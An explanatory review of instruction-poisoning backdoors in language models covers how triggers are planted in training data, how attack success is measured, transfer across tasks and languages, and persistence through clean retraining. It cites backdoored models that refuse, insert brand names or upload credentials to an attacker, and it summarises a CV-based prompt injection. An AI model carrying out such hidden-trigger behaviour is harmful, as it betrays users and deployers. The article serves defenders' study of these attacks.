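# Instruction attacks on language models: why they carry over to new tasks, survive retraining and are hard to remove

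## What an instruction attack is

An instruction attack tampers with a language model through the instructions in its training data. Models like those behind chatbots learn to carry out requests from large collections of examples, each pairing an instruction ("Say whether this film review is positive or negative") with an input and a correct response. Someone who can alter a small part of such a collection can teach the model a hidden rule, which it then follows whenever a particular wording appears in an instruction. The attacker changes only the instructions, so a person who checks the altered examples one at a time finds nothing wrong with the answers. Xu, Ma and colleagues named the attack in *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023).

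An attacked model is hard to repair because the hidden rule can operate on tasks whose training data the attacker never touched, and it can survive further training on clean data. To understand either property, readers need a rough picture of how developers train a language model.

### How training shapes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and a large model has billions of them. None is labeled with the fact or habit it serves.

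Training sets the weights through a long series of gradient steps. At each step the training software runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the correct tokens a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

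With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a slope of 2, the weight drops by 0.0001. With a slope of zero it stays where it is. (The methods in everyday use rescale the slopes before applying them, but the principle is the same.)

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, gives the objective as maximizing the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language and the world but no particular tendency to do what a user wants.

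Instruction tuning supplies that tendency. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good response y, and train the model to raise log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the probability of each token of the response given the prompt and the response so far. The arithmetic is that of pre-training, except that the model now learns responses *conditional on* the prompt. Any regular link between the wording of an instruction and the response that follows it is something the model can learn, whether or not anyone meant it to. (Engineers often call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.)

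Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that companies rarely do this just once in production and keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses similar comparisons but skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

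RLHF is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a network that imitates human taste or, for work such as mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running a unit test. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) uses the source of the score to distinguish preference training, where a learned judge scores the answers, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program does.

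Fine-tuning is any training after pre-training, including training that a customer later does on its own data. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA (for low-rank adaptation). For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, the developer trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a table of the original size, which is added to the frozen one. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the original. The 8 is the adapter's rank. An adapter is a small separate file that people can share, attach to a model and detach again, or merge permanently into the weights.

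### A poisoned classifier

Suppose a company wants a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its training data contains thousands of correctly labeled reviews, with instructions written by volunteers. One volunteer rewords the instruction on a small number of examples. The new wording, Q, is a sensible but slightly unusual way to ask the same question, and it appears only with reviews that really are positive.

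During instruction tuning, the model can lower its loss on those examples in two ways. It can learn to use the review's content, as intended, or to associate Q with "positive". Nothing in the data separates the two, because the collection contains no counterexample to the hidden rule, such as a review that pans its film, contains Q and is labeled "negative". If the model learns the shortcut, it answers "positive" whenever Q appears, however scathing the review.

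The volunteer poisoned the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, defines poisoning as interference with a model during training, either by planting malicious data or by modifying the training process. The rule now stored in the weights, "if Q, then positive", is a backdoor, and Q is its trigger. Terms vary widely between authors. The NIST glossary uses "backdoor pattern" for the trigger and "trojan" for the malicious modification. It adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the odd behaviour and become suspicious.

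Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditions than as one fixed string. They list single words, long templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. They also distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which fine-tuning changes a model's behavior generally and no trigger is needed. For example, the model may refuse too little or too much. A model can have both problems at once.

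### Measuring the backdoor

The company tests its classifier on 200 new reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative. With the ordinary instruction, the model labels 95 of each correctly, so its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 95%. A model that had never seen the poisoned examples would score about the same, so ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, also notes that a model's behaviour may look unchanged until the trigger appears.

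Now the testers put Q in front of the 100 negative reviews. The model labels 90 of them positive, so the attack success rate is 90%.

The second count leaves out the positive reviews because "positive" is the right answer for them anyway. A model with no backdoor and the error rates above would answer "positive" to 95 of the positive reviews and, by mistake, to 5 of the negative ones. Its attack success rate would be 50% over all 200 reviews but 5% over the negative ones alone. That 5% is the model's ordinary error rate, and it is also about as low as one should expect any repair to bring the figure. This minimum is different for every task and model, so a success rate means little until someone has measured an unpoisoned model in the same way.

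The two measures also have to be read together. A broken classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 50% and it has no trigger. Similarly, a repair can fail by reducing much of the model's useful ability along with the attack success rate. When the model writes free text instead of choosing a label, researchers must first define what counts as the attacker's behaviour, and teams that define it differently will report different rates for the same model.

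### How it differs from prompt injection

Instruction attacks are easy to confuse with prompt injection, which is better known, because both work through instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may well follow the hidden instruction, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text as one stream of tokens and has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

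That attack works entirely through the text given to the model at run time. The candidate never altered the model, and the same trick could work on a fresh copy of it. Deleting the hidden line removes the effect.

Wording Q is different because it contains no request to answer "positive". It appears to be an ordinary question about whether a review is positive or negative, and an unpoisoned model will answer it correctly. Nothing in the words links Q to "positive", so the link must be in the weights, and somebody must have changed them to put it there. A rough test for telling poisoning from prompt injection is to send the same text to a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If that copy misbehaves too, the text itself is causing the misbehavior. In the NIST taxonomy, the two attacks differ in what the attacker must control. Poisoning requires control of training data or the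 model itself, while prompt injection requires only the ability to query the model or edit a document that it will later read.

Injections and backdoors overlap somewhat in practice. An attacker might hide a backdoor's trigger in a web page or a CV, so that an injection delivers the trigger and the backdoor responds to it. Some researchers also use "backdoor" for attacks that don't change the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, counts in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, among the places where a backdoor can arise. Such a pattern disappears with the prompt, so removing it takes no retraining.

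### Where a backdoor can enter

Instruction data is the obvious entry point because the attack consists of changing it, and large instruction collections often depend on many outside contributors. But backdoors in general can be introduced at almost any stage.

An attacker's earliest opportunity is the web data used for training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that the pages at those addresses may change owners after the list is published and before someone downloads them. Publishers can help downloaders detect altered pages by issuing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original content. The hash doesn't help if a page was malicious from the start, and such pages are hard to find among trillions of tokens.

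Attackers can also plant a backdoor through preference data, again because it comes from many people. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a backdoor can pass through the reward model. Tampered comparisons teach the reward model to score some behaviour highly when a phrase is present, and the language model learns that behaviour as it is trained to raise its score. DPO has no reward model, so the tampered comparisons would act on the language model directly.

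Finally, a model that someone else trained may already contain the backdoor. Few organisations pre-train their own models, and most start from published weights or a company's fine-tuning service. Adapters increase this risk because, as Li and colleagues note, an attacker can upload a backdoored LoRA adapter to a sharing site and wait for people to download it, without needing access to anyone's training process.

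The route strongly affects how a company can repair the model. A company that ran its own instruction tuning still has the data and can search it for Q, or train again without the suspect examples. A company that downloaded a finished model usually has only the weights and may not know that there is a trigger. The route also determines how much training the backdoor must survive. A rule that enters with the web data must survive instruction tuning and preference training, whereas one that enters through the last adapter may face no further training.

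### What it means to remove a backdoor

Suppose the company finds Q, trains the model further, and announces that the backdoor is gone. The announcement could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the known trigger no longer works. The testers can easily check this by putting Q in front of negative reviews again. They find that the attack success rate has fallen from 90% to 5%, the rate an unpoisoned model would show. Sample size limits even this claim, because if the trigger fails on all of 100 test inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also covers only the exact trigger Q, on reviews like those in the test.

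A stronger claim is that no trigger for that behaviour works. The model might still respond to Q with its last few words missing, to a paraphrase of Q, or to a second trigger that the volunteer planted and nobody has found. Testers can refute this claim with a single example but cannot establish it by trying wordings one after another, because a trigger is a class of conditions. The claim should cover only wordings that make the repaired model answer "positive" but don't have that effect on an unpoisoned model, since any model that follows instructions will answer "positive" if a user plainly tells it to.

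The strongest claim of removal is that the association is gone from the weights. A model can stop acting on Q because the link between Q and "positive" no longer exists, or because further training has taught it a second habit that suppresses the first. The two models may behave identically. One way to tell them apart is to train the repaired model briefly on a few poisoned examples, alongside a control that was never poisoned. If the control needs several hundred gradient steps to learn the rule and the repaired model relearns it in ten, some of the association had survived. The surest way to remove it is what Vassilev and colleagues call exact unlearning, which is retraining without the bad data, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before the data was introduced. This takes the most compute and requires knowing which data were bad. Methods that take less compute adjust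 the existing weights and only approximate that result.

A filter can block an instruction attack, but it leaves the backdoor in the model's weights. Most deployed models run inside ordinary code that builds the prompts and handles the answers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The company could have its harness reject any instruction that contains Q. Its own users would then be safe from Q, but anyone who ran the same weights without the harness would still have the full backdoor.

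Published defences have different goals. Some try to find and disable particular triggers, while others try to keep a model safe in general as its weights change, so researchers can report success for two defences after measuring different things. Which kind of removal is good enough depends on how the model will be used. For a company that keeps the classifier behind its own website, it may be enough that the model no longer reacts to Q or to anything much like it. A developer who publishes weights for others to fine-tune has more reason to remove the association itself, because someone else's later training could unknowingly undo a suppression.

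## Experiments on transfer to tasks that were never poisoned

A company that finds wording Q in its film-review data will probably test its repair on film reviews. That test can miss much of the damage, because a backdoor may also work on tasks whose training data the attacker never touched. The amount of transfer varies a great deal between experiments, partly because researchers count it differently.

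### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues (NAACL 2024) attacked models from the FLAN-T5 (Google), LLaMA2 (Meta) and GPT-2 (OpenAI) families. They used four classification datasets, covering sentiment in film reviews, hate speech, emotion in tweets and types of question. In each dataset, they replaced the instruction on about 1% of the training examples, all of which already had the attacker's target label. They left the texts and labels unchanged, and the malicious instructions totalled only about 1,000 tokens.

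The rewritten instructions had an average attack success rate of 95.4%. The best of the methods that altered the examples instead, for instance by inserting words into the text, averaged 46.0%. (The same team also retrained poisoned models on clean data, tested models trained with RLHF and tried several defences.)

The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter little. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) note in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that Xu and colleagues got high success rates with almost any trigger, and that instructions a chatbot wrote for the attack did not clearly work better than other kinds. Someone trying to repair a model therefore can't expect a malicious instruction to look odd.

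Triggers placed in the text can succeed more than 46.0% of the time. Raghuram and colleagues put a three-word phrase at the end of film reviews, without changing the labels, and reached a success rate of 99.2% on FLAN-T5-small, a model with only 80 million weights. But they poisoned more of the data, 181 of 6,920 reviews (2.6%). Part of the instruction's advantage may be that it is always in the same place. When Raghuram and colleagues moved their phrase to a random spot in each review, the success rate fell to 63.8%.

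### What Xu and colleagues counted as transfer

Xu and colleagues studied two kinds of transfer, and only one involves tasks that were never poisoned. In the other, *instruction transfer*, an attacker poisons one dataset with an instruction written for another. This saves the attacker some work, but a defender who finds such an instruction in one dataset also has reason to search the others for the same wording.

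Xu and colleagues tested *poison transfer* in a zero-shot setting. They took a model poisoned on a single dataset and, with no further training, tested it on 15 others. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model gave the original dataset's target label. For example, if the attacker had poisoned film reviews towards "positive", then "positive" counted as a success even when the sensible answers to a question were "true" and "false".

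An unpoisoned model has little reason to answer "positive" to a true-or-false question, so its rate of "positive" answers should be close to zero, and even a modest rate would be evidence of a backdoor.

The measure is much less informative when the two tasks have the same possible answers. If the target label is "yes" and "yes" is also the correct answer to half of the new task's questions, an unpoisoned model scores about 50%, as the film classifier did when the count included positive reviews. A poisoned model that scored 60% would then be only ten points higher.

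The trigger in an instruction attack is also a problem because it is itself an instruction, which an unpoisoned model may follow. Wording Q is an instruction to say whether something is positive or negative. If a tester puts Q in front of a true-or-false question, an unpoisoned model might answer "positive" because it is following Q. Testers can correct for both problems by running the same inputs through an unpoisoned copy of the model and subtracting its score. Without that subtraction, an average over 15 datasets mixes cases where the label almost certainly came from the backdoor with cases where ordinary answers would produce much of the score. The most convincing cases are tasks whose own answers exclude the target label, tested with a trigger that doesn't mention it.

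Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only classification tasks. Their abstract describes the 15 datasets as generative, but success still meant producing one known label. Wan, Wallace and colleagues had reported a different kind of spread in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), where poisoned examples caused models to produce broken or useless text on tasks held out of the poisoning. Such text is easier to notice than a wrong "yes" among many correct ones.

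### Transfer between related domains

Raghuram and colleagues included the missing control, a model with the same fine-tuning but no poison. They poisoned SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and then tested both the poisoned model and the control on long film reviews (IMDB), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and product reviews (Amazon). All four datasets use the same labels, and the team counted only negative reviews that a model classified as positive.

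The poisoned model's success rate was 72.9% on IMDB, 85.0% on Yelp and 77.5% on Amazon. The unpoisoned model scored 6.7%, 3.0% and 3.7% on the same inputs, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor. These tasks are similar, and the trigger was in the review rather than the instruction, so the result doesn't establish that a backdoor transfers from film reviews to a task as different as translation. For transfer between similar tasks, it is cleaner evidence than the 15-dataset test.

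A high success rate on the poisoned task does not guarantee transfer. In another version of the experiment, the team inserted the phrase at the sentence boundary nearest to a random point in the review. The attack worked on 97.4% of SST-2 reviews, almost as often as before, but on only 23.1% of IMDB, 26.2% of Yelp and 30.5% of Amazon reviews. Attacks with similar success rates on the poisoned task can therefore differ by 50 percentage points on other tasks.

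An attack can also succeed more often on unpoisoned datasets than on a poisoned one. When the team poisoned SST-2 and IMDB together, using a four-word phrase, the attack succeeded on 79.2% of the IMDB reviews. The rates on the two unpoisoned datasets were 93.3% for Yelp and 99.5% for Amazon.

### Fragments and synonyms

Xu and colleagues found that a fragment of the poisoned instruction could still set off the backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed by poisoning IMDB and Yelp with the four-word phrase and then testing altered versions of it. Their control was a model fine-tuned the same way but without poisoned examples, which they tested with the full phrase.

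| What the tester inserts | SST-2 (untouched) | IMDB (poisoned) | Yelp (poisoned) | Amazon (untouched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full phrase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjective replaced by its closest synonyms | 99.7–99.8% | 95.7–96.4% | 93.6–96.7% | 93.4–95.8% |
| Adjective replaced by a looser synonym | 95.6% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| First three words | 90.7% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| Last two words | 87.9% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
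| Three words, without the adjective | 64.5% | 24.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Full phrase, unpoisoned model | 16.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

Close synonyms work almost as well as the original, so a filter that blocks only the exact phrase would miss them. Fragments are much less effective, and single words usually lose most of the effect. Using only one word of the three-word phrase from the earlier experiment lowered the rate on SST-2 from 99.2% to 20.9%. These results don't contradict Xu and colleagues, because a rewritten instruction is usually a full sentence, and a piece of it can contain more words than one of these short phrases.

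The SST-2 column is surprising because every fragment works better there than on the two poisoned datasets, even though the attacker never touched SST-2. Part of the gap is ordinary error, since the unpoisoned model also makes more mistakes on SST-2. Review length may explain more, because SST-2 reviews are short and two or three words make up a larger share of the input.

### Transfer between languages

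In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used open-ended replies to test whether poison in one language affects users of another. Their attack also changed the responses, so it is not strictly an instruction attack. They mostly used the 7.1-billion-weight version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and trained it on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. In the main experiments, they poisoned a fifth of the Spanish and a fifth of the Indonesian examples, about 3% of the total. They then translated the trigger into each test language.

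One model learned to begin its answers with a brand name, another to refuse in English, and a third to refuse in the user's language. The table gives the attack success rates for the ten languages that He and colleagues did not poison.

| Language | In BLOOM's pre-training? | Brand name | Refusal in English | Refusal in user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 99.8% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
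| French | Yes | 99.8% | 99.2% | 65.5% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 99.8% | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 99.2% | 99.2% | 88.7% |
| Chinese | Yes | 97.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| German | No | 1.7% | 60.2% | 21.5% |
| Russian | No | 2.0% | 82.3% | 32.0% |
| Japanese | No | 1.8% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Korean | No | 0.5% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Thai | No | 0.0% | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The brand name is the easiest of the three to interpret, because an unpoisoned model would almost never start an answer with the name of a defunct airline. It appeared almost always in five languages and hardly ever in five others. The average over all 12 languages, 58%, is not close to the rate in any of them.

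He and colleagues attribute the divide to pre-training, since BLOOM's pre-training data did not include the five languages at the bottom of the table. This fits most of the results, but the Russian version of the trigger produced English refusals 82% of the time. BLOOM could evidently connect that version with the Spanish and Indonesian originals, so something about the required response must also matter.

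Transfer was much more uniform in GPT-4o, which the team poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After training on French data alone, the model refused triggered requests in the user's language 99.5% of the time, averaged over the 12 languages, and after training on Chinese data alone, it did so 99.7% of the time. The older GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 88.7% after Chinese poisoning, with a low rate in Thai.

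The paper's widest claim, an average of 99% across 26 languages, comes from an easier test in which the instruction and its trigger stayed in French or Chinese and only the language of the reply changed. The result shows that GPT-4o will carry out the behaviour in almost any language, though the rate fell to 88.7% for Yoruba after Chinese poisoning. The team also tested whether the model recognises the trigger in other languages, but only in the original 12.

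### Model size and a failed replication

Larger models were often more vulnerable. In BLOOM, the average success rate for refusals in the user's language almost doubled between the version with 560 million weights and the one with 7.1 billion. Raghuram and colleagues cite similar findings by Shu and colleagues (2023) on instruction tuning in English, and suggest that a bigger model has more capacity to store a backdoor.

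Across model families, however, size and general ability are poor predictors of how well an attack transfers. He and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 95% in three scenarios on Google's Gemma, which has 7 billion weights. Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion and does better on several public benchmarks, stayed below 12% on two attacks that called for English output. This was partly because the test counted only English, and Llama 3 tended to produce the hostile sentence or the refusal in the user's language. Its score rose considerably when the team counted output in either language, although it still trailed the other models.

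The survey by Li and colleagues found no transfer between languages. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 examples in each of English, Chinese and French, and poisoned 200 of either the English or the Chinese examples so that a brand name appeared in the response. They either inserted the name at random or had GPT-5.1 work it in naturally. The cross-lingual success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, method, poisoned language and test language.

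They suggest that models this small may not represent different languages similarly enough for a backdoor to cross over. A simpler possibility is that the attack barely worked even in the poisoned language. In Llama-3.2-3B with English poisoning, the brand name appeared in 0.7% or 1.0% of English answers, depending on the method, which is two or three answers out of 300. Even if the behaviour had carried over fully to French, at a true rate of 0.7%, a test of 300 French inputs would have found no cases about one time in seven. Chinese poisoning worked better in Chinese, so its zeros in other languages are stronger evidence against transfer.

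Li and colleagues also used a different set-up from He and colleagues. They describe the altered responses but no trigger, and they poisoned one language at a time at half the rate. Another experiment in the same survey suggests that these differences matter. With a topic as the trigger and only 1% of the data poisoned, the same three models inserted the attacker's code in 64.5% to 71.5% of relevant answers, so models of this size can learn a backdoor. Whether one would carry over to other languages remains open until somebody repeats the test with an attack that works in the poisoned language.

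Research on ordinary abilities gives some reason to expect that it could. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on three benchmarks, using a score that separates transfer from general accuracy. They concluded that transfer from well-represented languages to less common ones is not broken in small models.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) is a closer comparison still, because it includes Llama 3.2 1B. The study tested whether prompts in other languages could extract personal details, such as email addresses, that a model had seen only in English text. For one type of data, English prompts extracted 340 items from Llama 3.2 1B, and prompts in French, Italian, Spanish and German extracted between 213 and 260. The researchers attribute the transfer more to multilingual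 training than to size, because GPT-J, an English-centred model with 6 billion weights, showed only weak transfer. The study concerns memorised data rather than backdoors, but its results make it hard to argue that a model with one billion weights is too small for training in one language to affect its output in another.

### Why the behaviour travels

The usual explanation is that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction and not to the content that follows it. The poisoned film reviews praise different things, such as the acting, the music or the script, so the only detailed wording common to all the poisoned examples is Q. Each gradient step raises the probability of "positive" given everything in the prompt. Over many steps, the adjustments that depend on Q accumulate, while those that depend on acting or music pull in various directions. The model ends up with something close to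 "if Q, then positive", a rule that is not specific to films. Raghuram and colleagues describe such an attack as getting the model to focus on the trigger instead of the legitimate parts of the prompt.

If that is right, changing the content should weaken the attack less than changing the trigger, and in one of their experiments it did. The full three-word phrase worked on 73% to 85% of reviews from unfamiliar domains, while a single word from it worked on 21% of reviews from the poisoned dataset.

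But content also matters. When the phrase was placed at random sentence boundaries, it lost most of its effect outside SST-2, which a pure "if Q" rule can't explain. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes learn the trigger together with other words that are common in the poisoned dataset, so the effective trigger includes more than the phrase. Text length is another possible explanation, because a random point can be far from the end in a long IMDB review but not in a short SST-2 review.

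The trigger can also be the content of a request rather than an instruction. He and colleagues poisoned French data so that any request about sport, or any mention of a particular politician, set off a refusal. In GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both triggers worked almost perfectly in the other languages they tested. Both kinds of trigger fit a broader version of the explanation, in which the model links the behaviour to whatever the poisoned examples have in common and the backdoor works wherever the model recognises that feature. He and colleagues also plotted BLOOM's internal state at the end of each triggered instruction. Cases where the backdoor crossed languages lay closer to the poisoned examples than cases where it did not. This fits the explanation, but the plot can't show that the closeness caused the transfer.

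### What a repairer has to test

Raghuram and colleagues' fragment experiment shows how testing only the poisoned task can mislead. The first three words of the trigger worked 46.5% of the time on the poisoned IMDB reviews but 90.7% of the time on SST-2, which was not poisoned and so gave a repairer no reason to test it. A repair could lower the IMDB rate to an acceptable level while the SST-2 rate stayed high, and nobody would know without testing SST-2.

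The company in the running example should therefore put Q in front of many kinds of input, starting with other review datasets. It should then add yes-or-no tasks, requests for free text, short and long inputs, and every language its users write in, especially those the model learned well in pre-training. For each, it should use an unpoisoned model given the same fine-tuning as a baseline. It should also test Q in different positions. When Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the phrase at the end of reviews but tested it with the phrase at the start, the success rate on Yelp dropped from 85.0% to 23.1%. A tester who tried only the start would have greatly underestimated the backdoor.

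If the backdoor makes a model answer "positive" to a translation request, the company can find such cases by searching its existing logs for labels that don't belong to the task. When the target label is also a normal answer, the company can detect the problem only by comparing the model's answers with known correct ones, so those tasks deserve most of the testing effort.

Each task also needs its own figure, since an average can hide a language or dataset in which the backdoor works every time. But when the company tests many tasks, some may show a high error rate by chance. If a fully repaired model has an ordinary error rate of 5% and the company tests 20 tasks with 100 inputs each, there is a more than 40% chance that at least one task will show a rate of 10% or higher. The company should test such a task again on fresh inputs before deciding that the backdoor is still active there.

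## Experiments on further training with ordinary data

A company that suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may train its model on more clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model for their own use do the same without suspecting a backdoor. In published experiments, clean training has left some backdoors almost intact and reduced the success rate of others to nearly zero. In one experiment, it made an attack work better. The experiments used different models, data and amounts of training, so their results conflict less than they seem to, but a company still can't easily tell which result applies to its own model.

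### Backdoors planted in film reviews

Xu and colleagues poisoned models on one of their four classification datasets, then trained them further on each of the other three with clean instructions. The table shows the attack success rate on the poisoned task before and after the further training.

| Poisoned dataset | Before | After film reviews | After hate speech | After tweets | After questions |
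|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | – | 78.9% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 97.5% | – | 97.0% | 100% |
| Emotion in tweets | 88.5% | 73.9% | 80.3% | – | 84.7% |
| Types of question | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.8% | – |

The largest relative fall in success rate was from 99.3% to 78.9%, a persistence of 79%. The paper reports no significant decrease in any combination, which is fair for most of the table, but a 20-point loss is hard to dismiss even with a reported spread of about 8 points. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the success rates that remained after retraining. The weakest triggers in the same paper succeeded 5% to 8% of the time on film reviews and about 35% on hate speech, which is probably close to what an unpoisoned model would score. The retrained models stayed far above both levels.

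The retraining was fairly short. The datasets have between 3,257 and 7,703 training examples, so the paper's usual three passes would amount to roughly 10,000 to 23,000 examples, counting repeats. The three biggest falls all came from retraining on hate speech or film reviews, the two largest datasets, so more training may have caused larger falls. But these are also the only datasets with just two possible answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the number of answers.

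Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, poisoned the same film-review dataset and found that further training weakened the attack much more. They taught small Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to answer with a fixed refusal whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained the models first on clean film reviews, and next on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean film reviews so that the models would not forget the original task.

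The paper's introduction puts the loss for representative attacks at 50% to 70%. The individual results are much more scattered. The next table shows success rates before and after the first round for three kinds of attack. (The paper also presents an attack built specifically to last, which the table leaves out.)

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of rare words | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
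| Trigger tuned for initial success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |

A backdoor that starts out strong doesn't necessarily last. The tuned trigger worked every time in all three models at first, but after one round of clean training it lost nearly all of its success in one model and about a quarter in another of similar size. The attack made by editing weights was mediocre at first but lost very little of its success in the two larger models.

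The second round reduced the tuned trigger's success rate to 15% in the smallest model and 29% in Llama. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the rate rose from 4% to 17%, although none of the new data contained the trigger. A company that tested its model only after the first round might have concluded that the repair was complete.

The film reviews in the second round may have helped to preserve backdoors. Cui and colleagues repeated that round on Qwen2.5-1.5B without the reviews, using their longer-lasting attack. The attack's success rate was 67%, compared with 100% when the reviews were included. Accuracy on clean reviews was also lower, at 81% instead of 88%. Further training on the poisoned task seems able to preserve both the backdoor and the model's accuracy on it, at least for this attack.

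That makes the first round harder to interpret, since it consisted entirely of film reviews and erased some backdoors almost completely. One difference from the experiment by Xu and colleagues is that a fixed refusal is never a correct answer to a film review, so every clean review trains the model against it. "Positive" is correct for about half of all film reviews, so clean training continues to reinforce it. The triggers also differed, as Xu and colleagues replaced whole instructions, while Cui and colleagues added 3 to 15 tokens to the prompt.

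### Thousands of steps of clean fine-tuning

Erosion was more consistent in two studies that trained for about 3,000 gradient steps. In the first, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They put all the poisoned examples at the beginning and continued with harmless instructions. After about 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps. (A caption in the paper gives 32,000, which doesn't match.)

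Much of the backdoor's weakening happened early. In runs of 10,000 examples, or about 310 steps, poison placed at the start was mostly ineffective by the end. The harmless instructions contained no dangerous requests, with or without the trigger, so the model was never trained to give the refusals that would have contradicted its backdoor. Clean data can evidently weaken a backdoor without addressing the unwanted behaviour.

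The other study concerns coding agents, models that work on software problems by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the agent read a particular comment in code, it issued a command that uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker.

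The researchers planted the backdoor with 1,000 updates to all of a model's weights, using 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the comment and the malicious command and once with neither. A second party, acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, then trained the model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 successful runs by coding agents, using eight runs per step, or almost five passes through the collection. The sets used for planting, clean training and testing had no software problems in common. A stage of reinforcement learning followed the clean training.

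The tests consisted of 100 unfinished agent runs containing the comment at a random point, plus 100 copies without it. A test counted as a success if the model's next action was the correct upload command, with the right file and destination. Before clean training, the backdoor worked in all 100 cases. Afterwards it worked in 8% of cases for the 3B model, 20% for the 7B and 7% for the 30B. With 100 tests, a measured 20% could reflect a true rate of about 13% to 29%, and the difference between 8% and 7% is too small to be meaningful. The rates also rose and fell during training, so the final figure depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

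An earlier version of the experiment used the same training settings but divided the data less strictly, so some material appeared in more than one set. After the same amount of clean training, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The 3B model's rate therefore differed sixfold between two nearly identical experiments. The overlap could explain the difference, although very few complete runs appeared in two of the relevant sets. The planting data shared two runs with the developer's data and one with the test data. Different runs of the same software problem may have overlapped more.

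The choice of data also mattered when Zhan and colleagues continued to train the 7B model. Another 3,100 steps on the original 5,000 runs reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 further steps on the same data left it at 16%. Switching instead to 4,871 runs that the model had never seen reduced it from 17% to 2% over 3,100 steps. This suggests that repeating old data has limited value and that developers should look for new data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new data, though, because the new runs were failed attempts at solving problems while the old ones were successes, and the model trained for longer on the new runs.

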